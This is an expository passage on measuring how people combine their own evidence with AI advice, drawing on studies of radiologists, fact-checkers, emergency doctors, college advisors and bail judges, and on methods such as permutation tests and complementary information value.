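Let P, H and A be the precision of the prior, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. Precision is the inverse of variance, and here it grows with the number of clues. The person's average squared error with the AI's help is

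1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

The first part is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. Alone, the person's error is 1/(P + H) and the AI's is 1/(P + A).

The table shows who does best when the prior and the person's evidence are equally precise. The numbers compare the AI's precision with the person's:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
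|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 90% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps because most of what it adds is new. Between 50% and 75%, a weak AI does harm and only a stronger one helps. Above 75%, the person with the AI is never the best choice. The 75% limit depends on how informative the prior is, but the 50% limit doesn't.

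A person who allowed for overlap would do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. All the harm in the table therefore comes from double counting. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, but they assume that people never learn to use AI better.

They also argue that a better AI won't necessarily overlap less with the people it advises. If it picks up more clues from the same pool, the share of its clues that people already have stays about the same. So a hospital that switches to a more accurate X-ray program may still have the same double counting. Giving the program the clinical notes could increase the overlap, because radiologists read those too. Adding a source that radiologists never see would help them more.

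### Distrust can hide double counting

The doctor who gave the program a fifth of its proper weight made the right decision about the scan for the wrong reason. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the model of Amin and colleagues by separating awareness of overlap from trust in the AI. It shows that distrust can reduce errors among people who count overlapping information twice, so full trust doesn't always give the most accurate decisions. A training course that raises doctors' trust could therefore make their decisions worse if they still don't allow for overlap.

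One way to distinguish the two is to give the same people two AIs whose evidence overlaps with theirs to different degrees. People who allow for overlap will give less weight to the AI that shares more of their evidence, while people who neglect it will give both the same weight, however much they trust AI in general.

Kong and colleagues tried this on data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Help from an AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave its advice only 28.5% of the weight they should have. Correcting this would raise accuracy by about 2.6 more points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The estimate of trust is precise, but the estimate of awareness isn't, because the small overlap gave people little opportunity to double count.

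Kong and colleagues suggest that low trust corresponds to Guo and colleagues' reliance loss, and poor awareness of overlap to Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss. The match is loose because double counting can also change how often someone relies on the advice. In the scan example, it raises the doctor's reliance level by making her adopt the program's advice when she should have kept her first answer. An evaluator therefore still needs the probabilities, or two AIs, to identify the cause.

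### Skipping the cause

A hospital that only has to decide which cases to automate may not need to know why people misuse the advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes measuring a single curve, V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability of x. The paper calls this curve a sufficient statistic because, under its assumptions, a designer needs no other fact about people's behaviour.

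The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is higher than that, a person should decide. If it is lower, people would do better by following the AI, so the designer should automate those cases.

They tested the idea on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave one below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

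From this curve, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky predicted how accurate five arrangements would be, and then tried all five on new participants:

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
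| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability for each case | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were close to the results. Showing people the AI's probability helped a good deal when they had to decide every case, but hardly at all when the AI had already decided the cases it was confident about.

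### Too much faith in oneself

The curve shows that people responded too little to a confident AI, but it doesn't show why. They may have underrated the AI or overrated themselves, and either would produce the same curve. To distinguish these explanations, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky went back to the probabilities people had stated and compared those given with the AI's probability to those given without it.

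Overconfidence was the main reason people weighed the advice wrongly. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. The researchers estimate that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people judged their own evidence accurately, but by only 0.1 points if they judged the AI accurately. It would rise by 2.2 points if they used their own evidence and the AI perfectly.

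The same kind of regression gives these fact-checkers a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own evidence, compared with the radiologists' 0.26 and 0.88. Suppose someone's own evidence justifies a probability of 70%, the AI's estimate is 30%, the two are independent and the prior odds are even. The right answer is 50%. A typical fact-checker would say 80% before seeing the AI's estimate and 66% afterwards, while a typical radiologist would go from 70% to 63%. Although their final answers are almost the same, the fact-checker needs to learn how often her confident answers are wrong, while the radiologist needs a reason to give the AI's advice more weight.

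This comparison can mislead if people exaggerate in their first answers. If the evaluator had put the fact-checker's stated 80% into the regression, her exaggeration would have counted as evidence, and the estimated weight on her own evidence would have been 1 instead of 1.6. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky therefore rescaled people's answers to match how often the statements were true. The radiology results hold with or without such rescaling.

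Professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves and be more open to advice. This explanation is a guess based on two experiments, which also differed in the task, the AI and the estimation method.

Advice can also weaken the evidence people bring to a case. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%. Overall this did little damage to their own judgement, but for statements the AI rated as probably false, their own evidence alone would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often. An evaluator should record how long people take, since people who look less carefully once the advice appears have less private information than their first answers suggest.

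### When the shortcut fails

The approach assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases it is shown for. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky explain that this is usually false when the person's evidence and the AI's are dependent, and give an extreme example in which the two are identical. If that evidence leaves every case at 50%, the AI displays 50% and the person is right half the time. Now suppose that the evidence settles every case, half of them true and half false, but the display shows only the average, 50%. The person has the same evidence as the AI, so she is right every time, twice as often as before, even though the display is the same.

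Amin and colleagues object that dependent evidence is one of the most important cases to understand. The fact-checking experiment doesn't fully answer them because it involved little dependence. The correlation between people's unaided judgements and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Even so, people without the AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. When radiologists and an AI read the same X-ray, their evidence is much more dependent, so predictions could be further off.

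The objection doesn't apply when a hospital has measured how accurate its doctors are at each AI probability and only wants to compare them with the AI alone at that probability. The hospital needs the assumption about overlap to predict what will happen with a different display or AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky make such a prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. They estimate that the best division of work would leave 13.9% of statements to people and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. But their participants could also search the web, so they may share more evidence with Sol than with the offline GPT-4o, and the old curve may no longer describe them.

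An evaluator can check for this by comparing people's unaided probabilities with the AI's, separately for patients who have the disease and patients who don't. If the two rise and fall together within each group, she should try the new display or the new AI on a sample of doctors before relying on a prediction.

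## When the private information was never recorded

Many evaluators have to work with records kept for other purposes. A hospital may have five years of data on the AI's scores, doctors' final decisions and patients' outcomes, but no record of what the doctors thought before seeing the scores or how the patients looked. Courts and universities that use risk scores keep similar records. Evaluators can sometimes use these records to show that people knew something the AI didn't, and to set a lower bound on the value of that knowledge. It is much harder to use them to show that people relied on the AI too much or too little.

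### What decisions reveal

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reason in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. Suppose a program gives two patients the same score, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. She may have noticed something, or she may just have been tired. If the patients she admits usually turn out to be sicker than those with the same score whom she sends home, tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

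The reverse doesn't hold. A doctor who admits every patient leaves no trace of what she knows, however much that is.

Comparing her accuracy with the algorithm's wouldn't show whether she has private information either. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two factors. The algorithm has data on only the first and uses it precisely. An expert sees both, but she registers only whether each is high or low, and she is inconsistent. She can be much less accurate than the algorithm, yet her answers contain information about the second factor that no algorithm could extract from data on the first.

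### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues' test looks for this information directly:

1. Pair up cases that have the same inputs to the algorithm, or inputs as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two human decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.

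If the decisions contain no information about the outcome beyond the algorithm's inputs, the real data should resemble the shuffled versions and have a typical number of errors. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled versions with fewer errors than the real data, with ties broken at random. A small p-value means that the decision makers would have been unlikely to do so well by luck.

When decisions and outcomes are both yes or no, a pair of cases with identical inputs matters only if the cases differ in both decision and outcome. Suppose a doctor sees two such patients, admits the one who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the one who recovers. Swapping her decisions would create a missed case and an unnecessary admission, which is worse however the hospital weighs the two errors, so the evaluator can run the test without choosing a scoring rule. If she had admitted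 both patients, or if both had recovered, a swap would not change the number of either error.

The choice of inputs to match on matters more. If the evaluator matches patients on everything the algorithm used, doctors can pass the test only by knowing something else. Matching on the algorithm's score alone also lets them pass by making better use of the same facts.

### Emergency departments

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a doctor can find out by asking.

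The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

Judged by accuracy, the doctors added little. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and they caught 99% of those who did. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% while admitting 80%, and would have been right about 60% of patients instead of 55%. The test gave a different picture:

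| Pairs compared | Pairs where a swap adds errors | Pairs where a swap removes errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Below 0.001 |

All the pairs matched exactly on the nine facts, except 265 in the last row. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs matter, largely because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. In 42 of those 44, they admitted the patient who later had an adverse outcome and sent home the one who didn't. Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm trained on the nine facts could fully capture the information these doctors used.

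The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, which Alur and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose two patients have bleeding that would stop by itself, and the doctor admits one and sends the other home. A specialist may treat the admitted patient urgently, which is recorded as an adverse outcome, while nothing is recorded for the patient at home. The pair would then look like evidence of the doctor's insight. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much reduced here because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on treatment, and because they could see who returned within 30 days. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from the counts alone how many of the 42 pairs arose in this way.

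### College advisors

The assumption fails completely in advising, because an advisor's job is to change what happens to a student. *Discretion in the Loop* adapts the test to this setting, using data from Georgia State University's part in a randomised trial of intensive advising supported by a risk-prediction program. Of the 1,037 students in the trial there, 520 had specially trained advisors. After four years, these students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher than the other group's, and they had earned six more credits.

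The advisors logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling, they used in each. The students' past risk scores were unavailable, but the researchers could still run the test because it compares students with similar data and does not use the scores.

One student told an advisor that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances. The advisor scheduled the student's classes in rooms close together, and the student got high grades. *Discretion in the Loop* calls an action like this "expertly targeted" if it improved the outcome, the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it worked better because of the circumstance the information described.

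The paper proves that nobody can establish this from the algorithm's data, the actions and the outcomes alone. For example, suppose students who receive a recommended schedule re-enrol more often than similar students who don't. The advisors may have used what they knew about each student to design a good schedule, or students who had already decided to return may have been the ones who asked for one.

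A link with bad outcomes is just as ambiguous. If advisors notice which students are in trouble and help them, those students may still do worse than others, so the researchers tested for links in both directions.

They found significant links for five of the 20 interventions. Developing a degree plan was linked to high grades that term, and recommending a schedule was linked to re-enrolment. Three others were linked to lower grades: asking the student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and discussing problems with progress towards the degree. First-year interventions had no significant link to results after four years.

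The five interventions account for 5,615 of the 8,385 uses that advisors recorded, so the paper describes 67% of interventions as potentially expertly targeted. This figure includes every use of an intervention if the intervention as a whole passed the test. An advisor who recommended the same schedule to ten students would add ten to the total.

Another doubt is that the researchers matched students on their characteristics at enrolment and on the current semester, but not on grades earned since enrolment. If the risk program also used those grades, an advisor who called a student in because of a poor grade last term would have been acting on information the program had, but the test could still count it as information the program lacked.

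In their written comments, the advisors mention personal circumstances, money problems and career goals, which supports the view that they used facts missing from the administrative data. An evaluator who has such notes should read a sample of them before interpreting a significant result.

### A minimum value for what the person knew

A small p-value is evidence that people had private information, but an evaluator may also want to know how much it was worth. Guo and colleagues' measure of what a new signal adds to people's decisions, which they call complementary information value, also works in the other direction:

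value of the decisions = R(AI's predictions and people's decisions) − R(AI's predictions)

where R is the rational benchmark for the information in brackets. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome from the AI's prediction alone, and another to predict it from the AI's prediction and the person's decision.
2. For each case, find the action with the best expected payoff according to each model.
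3. Score both actions against the actual outcome, and average the difference over all cases.

Return to the 100 patients with a 70% chance of disease, 60 of whom have the sign that only the doctor can check for. The sign is worth 8 correct decisions to her, because it raises the best possible score from 70 to 78. Suppose the records contain only the AI's 70%, her decisions and the outcomes:

| What the doctor does | Her correct decisions | Best possible using the AI's prediction and her decisions | Measured value |
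|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the AI for all 40 without the sign | 78 | 78 | 8 |
| Overrides it for a random 20 of those 40 | 74 | 74 | 4 |
| Never overrides it | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Overrides it for the 60 with the sign | 22 | 78 | 8 |

All four doctors know the same thing, and the measured value is never higher than 8. The measured value is a lower bound because a decision can't contain more information about the outcome than the doctor had when she made it. Someone with the AI's prediction and all of her private information could always do at least as well as someone with the prediction and only her decision. The gap between the measured value and the full value of her information is largest for the doctor who notices the sign and follows the AI anyway.

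The last doctor uses the sign backwards and gets only 22 patients right. Her decisions still have a complementary information value of 8, because anyone who knew her habit could reverse them. This value measures the information in people's decisions, so a high value is not a reason to let them decide.

Subtracting the scores from the last two benchmarks gives an evaluator a minimum for how much each doctor loses by misusing the information she has. The minimum is 78 − 22 = 56 for the doctor who reverses the sign. It is zero for the doctor who never overrides the AI, although she actually loses 8.

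The lower bound applies to the true frequencies, and an estimate from a small or overfitted sample can exceed it. The bound also fails if the decision changes the outcome. If treatment cures people, the decision to treat helps predict who recovers even when doctors choose patients at random.

The distance between a person's answer and the AI's is a poor guide to the value of the person's answer. A doctor who always states a probability ten points above the AI's adds nothing, because anyone could work out her answer from the AI's. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) show that, in a linear model, the value of a human judgement depends on how much it varies in ways the AI's doesn't, and on how well that variation predicts the outcome. They tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. By adding human judgements on three of ten aspects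 to the AI's assessments, they predicted reviewers' scores almost as well as they did using human judgements on all ten. They used a language model to extract the human judgements from written reviews, and caution that this probably makes the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice.

### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues calculated complementary information value for radiologists' written reports and the five image models mentioned earlier. They used a simple program to label each report positive, negative or uncertain for heart dysfunction, and took the true answer from two blood tests.

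Each model added at least 20% of the total available information value beyond what the reports contained. The reports also added information beyond what each model provided. That information could be something the radiologists knew about the patient or something they saw in the image that the models missed, and the calculation can't distinguish the two. Reducing a report to three labels also discards most of its content, so the labels probably understate the report's value.

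The estimates depend on the model used to make them. Three standard methods give values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the information in the X-rays, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues prove that an estimate can fall short of the best obtainable from the same model by at most twice the model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. The calibration errors they report put that limit between 0.05 and 0.08. For two of the methods, the limit is nearly as large as the estimate, so an evaluator should try several methods before quoting a single number.

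### House prices

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with 421 people recruited online to test whether the measure can predict which AI will help people most. The experiment concerns what an AI adds to people's decisions, but the calculation is the same for what people add to an AI's decisions.

Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses from six facts, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Guo and colleagues had disguised two of the facts as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both had average errors of about 14%. By the measure, the first AI could reduce an ideal user's average error by 4.61 percentage points and the second by 2.00.

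Some participants also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. For others, the screen additionally highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own guesses. The table shows how many percentage points the AI took off people's average error:

| | No explanation | Effect of each feature | Effects and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with more new information | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
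| AI with less new information | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Across all participants, the first AI reduced error by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra information clearly helped only when the screen showed people where it was. An evaluator therefore can't assume that people will use information just because it is available.

The improvements are larger than 4.61 and 2.00 because participants started from their own first guesses, whereas the measure starts from an ideal reader of those guesses, who has already corrected any tendency to guess too high or too low.

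The measure did fairly well on older data from 1,088 people who made judgements about art, sarcasm, cities and census records. It ranked art first and sarcasm second for how much AI advice could add, and people improved most on those two tasks. But it ranked census records above cities, and people improved more on cities.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Both methods need an outcome for every case, but in many records the decision determines whether an outcome is recorded, which is known as the selective labels problem. For example, when a defendant is jailed, the court never learns whether he would have missed his hearing if released.

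Suppose an algorithm gives 100 defendants the same risk. A judge releases 60 of them, of whom 6 miss their hearings, and jails the other 40. He may have jailed those 40 because of something he learned in the courtroom that was never recorded, so from the records alone, the number of them who would have missed a hearing could be anything from 0 to 40. An analyst who assumes it would be 10%, as it was for the released defendants with similar records, could mistake an informed choice for an arbitrary one. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that judges probably do use such unrecorded information, and that estimates which ignore it may be badly biased.

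Records from other judges can narrow the range if the court assigns cases at random. Say a more lenient judge receives 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 15 miss their hearings. If she had released all 100, between 15 and 25 would have missed them. Because assignment is random, the same range applies to the first judge's 100 defendants, apart from chance differences. Six of the people he released missed their hearings, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 he jailed would have missed theirs. That is at least 22%, compared with 10% of those he released, so he had noticed something that the algorithm's risk score left out.

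*Man and machine* describes a 2018 bail study that similarly used differences in leniency between randomly assigned judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about how much unrecorded information had influenced the decision. If a conclusion holds under all of them, the missing outcomes matter less.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

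In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ask whether judges' overrides add private information or bring back human mistakes. They analysed bail decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards. To measure the accuracy of overrides despite the missing outcomes, they developed what they call quasi-experimental tools, which treat a feature of a system's normal operation as if it were an experiment.

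*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

These results average over each judge's overrides, so they don't show whether a particular override was right. Some of the 90% may also have had private information but used it badly. Even so, the results are good evidence against assuming that judges who override an algorithm usually have a good reason. Banning overrides would probably make most judges' decisions more accurate, but it would lose the contribution of the minority who improve on the algorithm.

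### Decisions made after seeing the advice

If a doctor's answer wasn't recorded before she saw the AI's advice, an evaluator can't tell whether she dropped a doubt of her own when she agreed with it. The evaluator can still look for private information by comparing patients for whom she saw exactly the same advice. If the comparison leaves out part of what the AI showed her, such as a mark over a suspicious area of a scan, something she learned from the AI may look like private information.

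A recommendation can also change a decision without changing what anyone believes. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing how much judges stand to lose from certain decisions. For instance, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone who later misses a hearing if an algorithm recommended release.

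Elections can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates barely changed. An evaluator who had only the pre-election records might think the judges had come to trust the algorithm more.

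### Mistakes and preferences

When a judge jails a low-risk defendant, he may have misjudged the risk, or he may consider a missed hearing very serious. Rambachan (2024) explains that prediction mistakes are hard to identify because researchers know neither what decision-makers want nor what information they have. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* works out conditions under which researchers can identify systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test for such mistakes.

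An example shows why some assumption about preferences is necessary. Suppose a judge releases certain defendants who have never missed a hearing, and 30% of them miss the next one. He jails others who missed one hearing ten years ago. More lenient judges' records show that at most 20% of the jailed defendants would have missed their next hearing.

If the judge considers errors equally bad in both groups, no risk threshold can explain his decisions. He accepts a risk of at least 30% when he releases the first group, but refuses a risk of 20% or less when he jails the second. Private information doesn't explain this either, because a judge who used it correctly would jail people who were, on average, at least as risky as those he released. He must be giving too much weight to an old missed hearing.

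However, he may believe that anyone who has missed a hearing deserves less leniency. He would then apply a different threshold to each group and might still be judging the risks correctly. If his preferences could depend on every detail of a case, almost any pattern of decisions could be reasonable. The evaluator therefore has to name a characteristic that should matter only because it helps to predict the outcome, and limit what the missing outcomes could have been. The law can help the evaluator choose the characteristic. *Man and machine* notes that the law required the judges in the 2018 study to consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest.

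### What each kind of record permits

| What the records contain | What an evaluator can learn |
|---|---|
| AI's advice and final decisions | How often people override the AI |
| The AI's inputs and advice, decisions and all outcomes, if decisions don't affect outcomes | Whether people used private information, and a minimum for its value |
| The same, if decisions do affect outcomes | Whether decisions are linked to outcomes, which may reflect private information or the effect of the decisions |
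| Outcomes for some decisions only, with cases assigned to people at random | A range for the missing outcomes and, with further assumptions, whether a person's overrides improve on the AI on average |
| First answers as probabilities, advice, final decisions and all outcomes | Over-reliance and under-reliance, given the information in the first answers |

Only the last kind of record lets an evaluator compare what people did after seeing the advice to what they would have done without it. A hospital with years of records of the second kind can start by testing whether its doctors' decisions contain private information. If they do, the hospital can take a random share of new cases, ask doctors for a probability before showing them the advice, and use those cases to measure reliance.
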